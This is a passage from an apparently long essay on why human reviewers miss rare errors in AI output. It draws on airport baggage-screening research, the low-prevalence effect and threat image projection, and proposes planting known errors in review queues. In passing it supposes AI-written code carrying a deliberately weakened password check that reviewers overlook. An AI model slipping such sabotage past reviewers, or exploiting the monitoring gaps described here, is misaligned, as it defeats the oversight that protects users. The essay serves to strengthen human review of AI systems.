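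Software could monitor reviewers for signs of waning attention during a session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay constant. The airport field study is another reason not to rely on speed alone, because screeners got faster during their sessions at every level of workload, but their hit rate fell only when the load was high.

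To check directly whether detection falls during a session, a team needs to include planted errors and sound items both early and late. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 0.80 to 0.60, at the 5% significance level, it needs about 80 planted errors in each period. For a fall from 0.80 to 0.78, the size that Meuter and Lacherez found, it needs about 6,500 in each, even if every response counts as independent. A small team can therefore find out whether its sessions are far too long, but it is unlikely to detect a difference between 30-minute and 40-minute sessions.

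## Why rare errors are missed more often

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an hour-long test by Buser and colleagues, airport screeners flagged bags less readily when threats were rarer. A team that tests its reviewers on samples where half the outputs are wrong will therefore overestimate the share of errors they catch in a queue where one output in a hundred is wrong.

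### Searches for tools and weapons

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays that looked somewhat like baggage X-rays. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Wolfe and a larger team followed up in 2007 with simulated X-rays of bags that might hold guns or knives. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that people missed about 20% of the threats when there were 20 among 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 among 1,000.

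The main cause in the 2007 study was a stricter criterion, and later work supports this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. The criterion differed by 1.80 standard deviations, while the difference in sensitivity, 0.13, was indistinguishable from zero. Professionals were no less susceptible than novices. The 1.80 figure is probably too high, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects came with usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, so there is little evidence below 1%, where the error rate of a good AI system may lie.

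### Strict judgement, early stopping and slips of the hand

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that rarity changes two thresholds, the criterion for identifying a target and how long a person keeps looking before giving up. When someone checks an AI-written report, the first determines whether they count an odd sentence as an error. The second determines whether they reach that sentence at all, so lowering the criterion doesn't help them catch errors on pages they haven't read.

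Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people who answer "no target" hundreds of times in a row may press that key out of habit, even when they have seen the target. Their 20 participants looked for a tool among 3 to 18 greyscale objects, with a tool present in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Half of the participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer. As prevalence fell, people without that key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools, while people with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Almost all the corrections reversed misses, and people without the key slowed down just after missing a rare tool, as if they had noticed the mistake.

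The uncorrected average hit and false-alarm rates suggest a change of criterion, because they give a d' of about 3.7 in all three blocks while c rises from 0.59 to 1.37. Anyone who had only those two rates could mistake a habit of pressing "approve" for a stricter standard for flagging errors.

Habit is only part of the explanation. In a 2010 study by Wolfe and Van Wert, threats appeared in 98% of bags. According to the abstract, which Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, false alarms rose, as expected if people had loosened their criterion, but the very frequent "present" answers did not get faster. Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty key presses mattered in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image.

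Lapses in attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people searching at 10% or 50% prevalence and attribute most misses of rare targets to it. This is consistent with the lapses found in vigilance experiments, but harder to reconcile with the finding that people with a correction key recovered most of their misses within moments. The two results may differ because the tasks were different.

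### The threshold an ideal reviewer would use

Some of the effect is what a sensible reviewer should do. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing, a miss costs C_miss and a false alarm costs C_FA. Having read an item, the reviewer should flag it if the expected cost of passing it is higher than the expected cost of flagging it:

P(error | evidence) × C_miss > P(sound | evidence) × C_FA

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item contains an error equal the prior odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier this evidence is from a faulty item than from a sound one. Here p is prevalence. Rearranging gives the likelihood ratio at which to flag:

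β = ((1 − p) / p) × (C_FA / C_miss)

With two equally wide bell curves, the likelihood ratio at criterion c is e raised to the power d' × c. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln(β) / d'

The table applies this to a reviewer with the d' of 2.49 used in the earlier example.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Misses per 10,000 items | False alarms per 10,000 items |
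|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 89% | 10.7% | 533 | 533 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.88 | 64% | 1.7% | 358 | 150 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.85 | 27% | 0.1% | 73 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.27 | 83% | 6.4% | 17 | 637 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.20 | 52% | 0.7% | 5 | 72 |

At 1% prevalence, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should let 73 of the 100 errors through. That reviewer makes 83 mistakes in total, compared with 515 for the reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 80 errors.

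People who miss rare errors may thus be reasoning well but misjudging how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the best hit rate at 1% prevalence is 83%. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a criterion of 0.40, behaves as if a miss were as bad as about 36 false alarms.

The formula also predicts how far the criterion should move when prevalence changes. This prediction does not depend on how harmful misses and false alarms are, as long as those harms stay fixed. When prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, an observer with Fleck and Mitroff's d' of 3.7 should raise c by 1.04. Their participants raised it by 0.78, about three-quarters as far, which suggests that people do not overreact to rarity. The problem is that they had no sound basis for their starting criterion, and nobody has told them how harmful a miss is.

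### Games, clinics and checkpoints

Mitroff and Biggs tested much lower prevalences with data from a mobile game in which players inspect baggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs report that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, which accounted for 92% of the variation in detection.

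The frequency of each individual item mattered here, so reviewers can still miss a rare kind of error in a queue with plenty of errors. Reviewers of AI-written code who see a missing test every hour might overlook a deliberately weakened password check that appears once a month. But players had also had little chance to learn what the rare items looked like, so lack of practice may explain part of the gap. If so, training on rare errors would help more than urging people to be suspicious.

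Early evidence from hospitals conflicted. Gur and colleagues found in 2003 that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease in a laboratory. Ten years later, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect in the clinic. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that readers missed more of the same cancers at 1% prevalence, in what they took to be real cases, than when half the cases in a laboratory set had cancer. False positives were also lower at 1% prevalence, but not significantly.

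The two arms differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because readers should have tried harder for patients they believed to be real. That argument is persuasive about motivation, but a busy clinic also has interruptions and time pressure that a laboratory lacks.

Newly trained airport screeners showed the effect as well. Wolfe and colleagues gave them five sets of bags, and threats were rare in all but the fourth (*Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Scientific American). Screeners detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Practice could have contributed to the improvement in the fifth set, since it always came last.

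### When rarity widens a category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people more likely to flag borderline cases. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots fell from 50% to 6% of the total, people began to call ambiguous dots "blue" that they had earlier called "not blue". The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change.

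Under the prevalence effect, reviewers apply a stricter criterion for flagging errors and miss more of them, while under concept change they apply a looser one and raise more false alarms. If the reviewer in the queue of 10,000 loosened the criterion from 0.40 to 0, they would catch 89 errors instead of 80, but their false alarms would rise from 495 to about 1,055.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback largely determines which effect appears. They repeated the dot task online with 60 people, 51 of whom they analysed, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without warning. People became stricter about calling a dot blue when they were told after each answer whether it was right, and looser when they were not. Sensitivity hardly changed either way.

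The proposed explanation is that people can monitor both how often they say "no" and what kinds of mistakes they make. Without feedback, they notice that they are saying "no" more and more often, and compensate by saying "yes" slightly more. When they get feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less often. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had done the feedback condition first did not start saying "yes" more often without feedback, because they had kept the stricter habit.

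Caruso and colleagues report that Wolfe's large 2022 online study of skin lesions found the same dependence on feedback, though the widening without feedback was weak. In two later experiments they describe, on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the prevalence effect but did not reverse it. Across all the studies they collected, feedback after every trial increased the criterion shift by about 0.97 standard deviations.

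Most people who review AI output never learn whether a given approval was right. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the problem for them, but it can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found a threefold rise in misses, although they announced the prevalence before each set of trials. Mammogram readers know from years of work that cancer is rare. Knowing the base rate, whether from being told or from experience, may be enough to make people require more evidence before they flag something.

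A single reviewer could plausibly show both effects. When real threats become rare in a stream of chat transcripts, the reviewer may start to count a sarcastic remark as a threat, and also miss a real threat on the thirtieth page because they stopped reading before they reached it.

### Remedies

Warnings alone do little. Fleck and Mitroff told all their participants that targets would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically, but those without a key for correcting their answers still missed 31% of targets. Changing the question worked much better. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each. Reviewers of AI reports could likewise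 be required to name the least well-supported claim before approving a report, although a method that worked with pictures may not work with prose.

Forcing people to slow down has had mixed results. Wolfe's team issued "speeding tickets" for fast answers, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff point out that people may have just waited before starting to search. Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which enforced delays did reduce the criterion shift. A timer that greys out the "approve" button for five seconds has the same potential problem as the tickets, because reviewers could wait without reading.

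The formula for β implies that adjusting payoffs should help, and it seems to. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward diminishes the prevalence effect. Adjusting payoffs should also increase false alarms, which is acceptable if the payoffs match the actual harm from misses and false alarms.

Feedback can help if it exaggerates misses. In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012), Schwark and colleagues told participants that some of their correct rejections had been misses, and detection improved. They suggest that people try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. At 1% prevalence and a d' of 2.49, that strategy would give a hit rate of about 47%, compared with 27% for someone minimising total mistakes and the 83% that would be justified if misses were much more harmful than false alarms. But in a mammogram task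 by Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated feedback made people too ready to report cancer. It also requires lying to reviewers about their work, which few employers could keep up for long.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 succeeded. It placed short bursts of frequent targets with feedback among long stretches of rare targets without feedback. People became more willing to report a target during the bursts and remained so in the stretches that followed. They also raised more false alarms.

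Two other remedies reduced misses without that drawback. One is letting people undo an answer, which is easy to add to a queue that reviewers work through quickly. The other is having software highlight suspicious areas only after people have searched for themselves. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people searching mammograms missed less this way than when the highlights appeared from the start. Letting people choose whether to see the highlights worked poorly because few chose to.

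Adding reviewers can increase misses if the majority decides. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed data from students who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majorities of seven missed more, because a majority vote misses any item that most of its voters miss. If three independent reviewers each catch 27% of errors, their majority catches 18%. Flagging every item that any of them objects to would catch 61%, with about 30 false alarms in the queue of 10,000. Real reviewers tend to miss the same hard items, so the gain would be smaller.

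Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app, where 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. Some people answered yes or no, and others gave a probability. When 20% of the feedback items also showed cancerous cells, the combined yes-or-no labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The averaged probabilities missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of around 3%, after two corrections, one to each person's probabilities and one to the group's average. The correction uses images with known answers to estimate how much too low people's probabilities are, then adjusts their probabilities for the other images.

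Correcting individuals alone raised misses to around 60%, but correcting the group average helped. This suggests that labellers often sensed that a cell might be cancerous, but not strongly enough to say "yes", and a yes-or-no button doesn't record that weaker suspicion.

### Fewer errors in AI output

As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, and an ideal reviewer needs stronger evidence before flagging an output. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a drop in the error rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the ideal reviewer's hit rate from 83% to 52%. Keeping it at 83% would make sense only if a miss were about 500 times as bad. Fewer errors still get through, five per 10,000 outputs instead of 17, so the system can be safer even though reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. This may not hold if the remaining errors are more harmful than the ones the system stopped making.

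*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how long a person should keep checking a draft. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if missed. Checking then stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the true error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves, so the share of drafts that go out wrong stays at 0.85%. The reviewer would catch 92% of errors when 10% of drafts are wrong, 58% when 2% are, and none below the threshold. In this model, a better AI saves time, but fewer wrong drafts go out only once the error rate is so low that nobody checks. The result depends on the assumed detection curve and on there being one important error per draft.

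Pay can make the problem worse when it depends only on observed accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that under such a scheme, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as AI accuracy approaches 100%. Correcting 80% of the errors raises final accuracy from 99% to 99.8% at 1% prevalence, but only from 99.9% to 99.98% at 0.1%. A bonus tied to such a small difference has to be very large to justify the reviewer's effort.

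Low sensitivity magnifies all of this, because the best criterion is ln(β) divided by d'. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors with a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d' of about 1.13. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer with that sensitivity would make the fewest mistakes by approving virtually everything, catching fewer than one error in a thousand. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calculates that catching 90% of errors with 5% false alarms requires a d' of 2.93. With that sensitivity, the strategy that minimizes mistakes at 1% prevalence catches about 46% of errors. Giving reviewers better evidence on the screen therefore reduces the effect of rarity as well as improving detection in general.

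Qualified people miss errors that occur at realistic rates. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites clinical summaries with hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%, and a court filing with invented precedents that both the lawyer and the trial judge missed. Without a count of the errors people caught, these cases cannot show that rarity caused the misses.

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of errors in AI output and measured how people's hit and false alarm rates changed. The closest is Lijo's, which used an AI model to check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when the rate was correct, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. In a human version with a 1% error rate, reviewers would have to read 10,000 outputs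 to see 100 errors. Comparing error rates of 20% and 5% would require far fewer outputs and would at least show whether the effect found with pictures also occurs with text.

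## Planting known errors in the queue: threat image projection

If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, one remedy is to plant known errors in the queue. Airports have done this for more than two decades with threat image projection (TIP), which adds fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. One study of TIP covers almost 1.2 million planted threats.

### From image library to test score

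TIP uses a library of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European airport that had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every threat from four angles. While a screener inspects passengers' bags, the software picks a bag and a threat at random and merges their images, placing the threat in a random position. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.

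A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software had inserted one. If it had, the screener examines the same bag again without the inserted item, because the bag might also contain a real weapon. If it hadn't, a colleague searches the bag by hand or tests it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't respond to an inserted item within a set time gets a message about the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

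The software stores each response as a hit or a miss, and the screener's TIP score is the share of hits. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass an image-interpretation test before they resume screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Some airports also tie rewards or penalties to the score. Supervisors can adjust how often threats appear, which kinds appear and how long screeners have to decide, according to the manufacturer Rapiscan Systems.

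### Origins in US aviation tests

Before TIP, screeners at major US airports caught 80% of the dangerous items in 2,419 government tests, and regional results ranged from 34% to 99%. These figures come from GAO's *Aviation Security* (1987), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. In 1990 Congress directed the FAA to improve human performance in airport security, and TIP was part of the response.

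*Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)* (Fobes and McAnulty, 1995) describes a planned trial at Los Angeles International Airport. In one terminal, 24 screeners would work with TIP, and in another, 30 would work without it. Both groups would take a computer test before the trial, four weeks later, and eight weeks after that. Each test would hide 25 bombs among 200 bag images. The FAA would judge TIP by whether it increased hits and sensitivity (d') without increasing false alarms.

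*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes a planned second trial with checked-baggage scanners that raise alarms automatically and leave a screener to decide whether each one is real. Nearly every threat these screeners report turns out to be harmless, and false alarms tend to have unpleasant consequences, so Cormier and Fobes expected screeners to become steadily less willing to flag bags. They planned to insert one threat image per 75 bags and later halve the rate to see whether performance held up. They also warned that it might be hard to separate what screeners learned about bombs from the extra motivation that TIP gave them.

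Adoption was uneven. Stefani (1999), of the Department of Transportation's inspector general's office, reported that the FAA had agreed that year to issue procedures for running TIP. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that TIP would soon reach passenger checkpoints. In 2003, GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening* found that the Transportation Security Administration, which by then ran the checkpoints, was not using it. The agency later adopted TIP, but GAO (2016) still recommended that it collect complete results from its airports and analyse them nationally.

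### Raising prevalence, giving feedback and measuring people

TIP raises the prevalence of threats, so that screeners expect to find them. It also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, because real bombs hardly ever appear, and it measures how well each screener detects threats.

These uses can conflict. Frequent planting keeps screeners expecting threats, but their scores then measure detection under that expectation, and they might do worse if the planting stopped. Immediate feedback may motivate screeners, but it also teaches them what the library's images look like, which can inflate later scores. A very easy threat may remind screeners to stay alert but does little to distinguish good screeners from poor ones. Showing that TIP measures detection well therefore doesn't establish that it improves detection.

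### How many planted threats make a reliable score

The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Chance affects TIP scores a good deal, since one screener may happen to get several easy images in a row. A reliability of 0.7 is a common minimum for first impressions and for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

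The researchers analysed 1,199,838 TIP events from 728 cabin-baggage screeners at an international airport in Europe. In each event, the software inserted one fictional threat. The data covered four years from July 2015, and the software aimed to insert threats into 2.9% of bags. For each half-year, the researchers sorted every screener's events by date, paired neighbouring events and randomly split each pair between two halves of the data. They then correlated the screeners' hit rates in the two halves, repeated the split 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

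Each half contains only half the events, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full score. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. It predicts the reliability of a test k times as long as the original:

r_new = k × r_old / (1 + (k − 1) × r_old)

In the first half-year, 93 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling that to 186 events would give 2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7), or 0.82. By the same formula, raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 takes 1.71 times as many events, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 takes 3.86 times as many. The formula's predictions closely matched what Buser and colleagues observed when they varied the number of events.

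| Half-year | Events for 0.7 | Events for 0.8 | Events for 0.9 | Screeners with too few events for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 | 25% |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 | 21% |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 | 82% |

The number of threats a screener must see for a reliable score doubled as hit rates rose. The average hit rate was below 90% only in the first five half-years. When nearly all screeners catch almost every threat, their scores bunch together at the top, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. Chance error also shrank, but the differences between screeners shrank faster. In the last half-year, no screener saw the 728 threats needed for a reliability of 0.9. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

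Hofer and Schwaninger had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about cabin baggage in 2005. They followed 333 screeners for seven months and found a correlation of only 0.33 between hit rates on odd and even days. The correlation between successive periods of one to three months was at most 0.58. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, however, the correlation between odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

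The cabin figure is low partly because Hofer and Schwaninger did not correct for splitting the data, as Buser and colleagues point out. The Spearman–Brown correction raises 0.33 to 0.50 and 0.58 to 0.73. Hofer and Schwaninger offer two explanations for the rest of the gap. First, the cabin images were so easy that most screeners may have reached ceiling performance before the study began. Second, the cabin system inserted each threat at random into an image of a passenger's bag, so the threat's difficulty varied, whereas the checked-baggage system showed complete images prepared in advance, with the threat always in the same place in the same bag.

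### TIP scores and covert tests

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, because a screener might be consistently good at spotting projected images but poor at spotting real bombs. Covert tests help to check this. An auditor tries to carry a prohibited item past the checkpoint, and the quality-control team records whether the screener finds it.

Buser and colleagues compared the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests with the TIP scores of the screeners who faced them, controlling for the kind of item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and the X-ray machine. The odds of passing a covert test were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. Screeners passed 79% of the tests overall. Based on that average, a screener one standard deviation above the mean TIP score would pass about 85%, and a screener one standard deviation below it would pass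 about 72%.

TIP scores therefore seem to rank screeners sensibly, although earlier work by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. High scorers may not have greater sensitivity, because someone who flags bags readily will also do well on both TIP and covert tests. Hit rates were also higher for TIP than for covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats probably catches a smaller share of real ones.

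Covert tests take too much work to replace TIP for measuring individual screeners' performance. The screeners in this analysis averaged 2.5 covert tests each, compared with 1,072 TIP events. But covert tests can assess hand searches and pat-downs, which TIP cannot, and they give screeners a reason to expect threats that the software did not insert.

### Artefacts, familiar images and missing false alarms

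Inserted threats do not always look real. In the 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 professional screeners rated 600 TIP images from their own airport and judged 34% unrealistic. Some images had visible artefacts, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would plausibly do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, but only 8% of those projected into bags.

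Screeners who look for artefacts could score well and still miss real weapons. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) estimated the size of this problem by having 83 other screeners search the same images, with and without the threats. In their model, threats at odd angles to the objects around them were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be found. About one image in six had this flaw, so removing it would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to penetrate other objects were no easier to find.

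Uncluttered bags distorted the scores much more. Leaving them out lowered the detection rate by about 10 points. A planted threat can therefore look authentic and still be easier to detect than a real one, because a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag.

Familiarity with the images may also inflate scores. The average screener in Buser and colleagues' data saw 345 TIP images per half-year, or 2,760 over four years at that rate. That is more than the two libraries held at any one time, though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The rise in hit rates could therefore reflect memory as well as skill, and the data are not enough to separate the two. Cormier and Fobes had planned a direct check in 1996, in which screeners would see eight images from three weeks earlier mixed with eight new ones and say which they had seen before.

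TIP for cabin baggage also lacks a proper false alarm rate. The software can count alarms on bags without an inserted threat, but some of those alarms are justified because the bag contains a real weapon or too much liquid. Hofer and Schwaninger found that the rate of alarms on bags without an inserted threat ranged from 0% to 19% across screeners, so two screeners with the same TIP score could differ greatly in how many harmless bags they stop. Checked-baggage systems avoid this problem by mixing prepared images of harmless bags with prepared images of threats.

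The feedback creates another risk, which Schwaninger described in 2009. If the only threats screeners see are inserted ones, they may take a message that nothing was inserted to mean that the bag is safe, and relax just after noticing something suspicious. Frequent covert tests counteract this habit because some of the bags that trigger the message then contain a prohibited item.

### Whether TIP improves the detection of real threats

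The evidence that TIP improves detection is much weaker than the evidence that it measures detection. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* states that fictional weapons improve the detection of real ones, but its data come from a survey of radiologists' attitudes. In the covert tests, screeners with higher TIP scores found more smuggled items. Because every screener in the study worked with TIP, the tests cannot show whether it made anyone better.

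The Los Angeles trial included a comparison group, but Buser and colleagues cite no result from it in their paper thirty years later. Any result would have left much of the question open, because the two groups worked in different terminals for different airlines, and differences in staff or baggage might have affected the outcome. One in eight test images contained a bomb, so the test could show whether TIP had taught screeners to recognise bombs, but not whether it kept them alert when bombs almost never appear. Cormier and Fobes acknowledged in their plan that a test with many targets can change how readily screeners flag images.

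Comparing detection before and after TIP doesn't settle the matter either. Screeners caught 80% of test items in the US figures from 1987, before TIP, and 79% in Buser and colleagues' covert tests, after it, but the tests differed in items, machines, country and difficulty.

The indirect evidence is more encouraging. Threat image projection gives screeners extra targets and feedback, much like the bursts of frequent targets that made people in Wolfe's 2007 experiments more willing to report rare ones.

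We can expect less than the full benefit at a checkpoint for two reasons. Players of the baggage-screening game missed rare kinds of item even though other kinds were common, so using TIP to show screeners many guns may do little to help them find an unusual bomb. Screeners who can tell inserted threats from real ones could also learn to expect only the inserted ones. TIP probably helps screeners find real threats that resemble those in its library, but no published checkpoint trial seems to have measured by how much.

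### What planting could do for AI review

Suppose a team adds about 313 outputs with planted errors to a queue of 10,000 AI outputs, 100 of which contain real errors. Prevalence rises from 1% to 4%. By the ideal-criterion formula, a reviewer with a d' of 2.49 who wants to minimize mistakes should lower the criterion from 1.85 to 1.28, which would raise the hit rate from 27% to 49%. The reviewer would catch 49 real errors instead of 27, but would also raise 58 false alarms instead of 10 and have to read the added outputs.

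This calculation assumes that the reviewer can't distinguish planted errors from real ones and cares equally about missing either. A reviewer who didn't mind missing planted errors would have no reason to flag more. Even without planting, reviewers would shift by the same amount if they came to believe that a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm. But according to a 2010 study by Lau and Huang, quoted in *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, stricter instructions are probably futile, whereas mixing in fake targets gives people the experience they need to catch real ones.

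Heavy planting also changes the performance the team is trying to measure. The team could infer little from a 49% hit rate at 4% prevalence about how many errors reviewers missed before planting began. To estimate that, it would have to plant errors sparsely. Ten planted errors per 10,000 outputs would raise prevalence only to 1.1%, but the team would need 100,000 outputs to collect 100 responses to planted errors.

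### How many errors to plant

With 100 planted errors and an observed hit rate of 0.80, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or 0.04. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 percentage points, on each side of the observed rate. Halving the interval requires four times as many planted errors. The table assumes that planted errors make up 3% of the queue and that a reviewer spends one minute on each output.

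| Planted errors | 95% interval around 0.80 | Outputs to review | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 833 | 14 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 3,333 | 56 |
| 250 | ±5 points | 8,333 | 139 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 13,333 | 222 |

Comparing two interfaces or two session lengths takes more data. A team needs about 290 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 0.80 and 0.70 at the 5% significance level. Ten reviewers per group could review that many in roughly two working days. The number needed is somewhat higher in practice because responses from the same reviewer tend to be similar.

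Small samples are riskiest when a score has consequences. If the pass mark is 0.75, a reviewer whose true hit rate is 0.80 will fail 22% of tests with 25 planted errors and 9% of tests with 100. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing queue designs than for judging individuals, unless each person has responded to several hundred.

### Making planted errors realistic

Software for cabin baggage has to insert each threat image into the scan of the bag on the belt, because screeners can see the passengers and their luggage. People who review AI text usually see only what is on the screen, so a team can prepare complete outputs in advance and discard the implausible ones, as checked-baggage systems allow. The team can also include outputs known to be sound to measure the false alarm rate. Live approval prompts are harder to imitate, because the developer knows what the agent has been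 doing and a planted command has to fit that activity.

Errors that users or auditors have found in real outputs are probably the best ones to plant, because invented errors may be more conspicuous than a model's real mistakes. The baggage results suggest planting them in long, complicated outputs as well as simple ones. Their formatting, timestamps and loading times should match the rest of the queue. TIP seems to achieve this, since all nine screeners in the 2022 interviews said that nothing outside the image, such as a short delay, gave inserted threats away.

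To check whether planted errors are realistic, the team can ask experienced reviewers to guess which errors are planted. It can also compare hit rates on planted and real errors. Monichetti and Snyder (2000) proposed a similar comparison for X-ray images in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*. The library of planted errors needs to be replaced regularly because reviewers may come to recognise its contents, and a new AI model may make different mistakes from the old one.

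### Safe handling and disclosure

Planted errors must not reach customers, databases or training data. The software can keep the list of planted items hidden from reviewers, score each decision and then discard the item. Approving a planted command should not run it, and flagging a planted transcript should not suspend anyone's account. If the team altered a real output to create a planted error, someone still has to review the original, just as screeners look at the bag again.

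Reviewers may also mistake a planted error for a real one and alert colleagues. Radiologists raised this concern when the survey asked them about planting fictional patients among their cases. Of the 153 who responded, about a tenth of those invited, 84% saw confusion over calling in abnormal results as a barrier, 89% cited time away from clinical work, and 63% cited the distraction of wondering which cases were real. Only 31% thought planting fictional patients was a good idea, while 44% did not.

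Telling reviewers that an item was planted as soon as they flag it prevents false alerts, but it could also make them less careful about a real error once they learn it wasn't planted. This risk is smaller if real errors are fairly common. In the example with 4% prevalence, 49 of the 107 unplanted outputs that the reviewer flags contain real errors, so reviewers who learn how those cases turn out will see that an unplanted output can still be wrong. If real errors were a hundred times rarer, almost all of those flags would be false alarms, and a second person should check each one even if the first reviewer now thinks the output is fine.

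Airport screeners know that TIP is used to monitor them, and there is a good case for telling AI reviewers about planted errors too. Immediate feedback reveals that errors are planted after the first one anyway, and people who discover a secret test may distrust later ones. Disclosure also avoids the dishonesty of the false-feedback experiments, since every message about a planted error is true. Reviewers don't need to know in advance which items are planted. A short audit without disclosure or feedback might measure ordinary performance better, but it wouldn't help keep reviewers alert.

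A team could test whether planting helps people catch real AI errors by randomly assigning reviewers to queues with and without planted errors, then having experts recheck every output. Only real errors should count, because reviewers might just have learned to spot planted ones. If planting raised the hit rate from 27% to 49%, the team would need about 75 real errors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, or 7,500 outputs per group at 1% prevalence. Detecting a rise from 27% to 35% would take about 520 real errors per group, or 52,000 outputs.

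## The order and grouping of items

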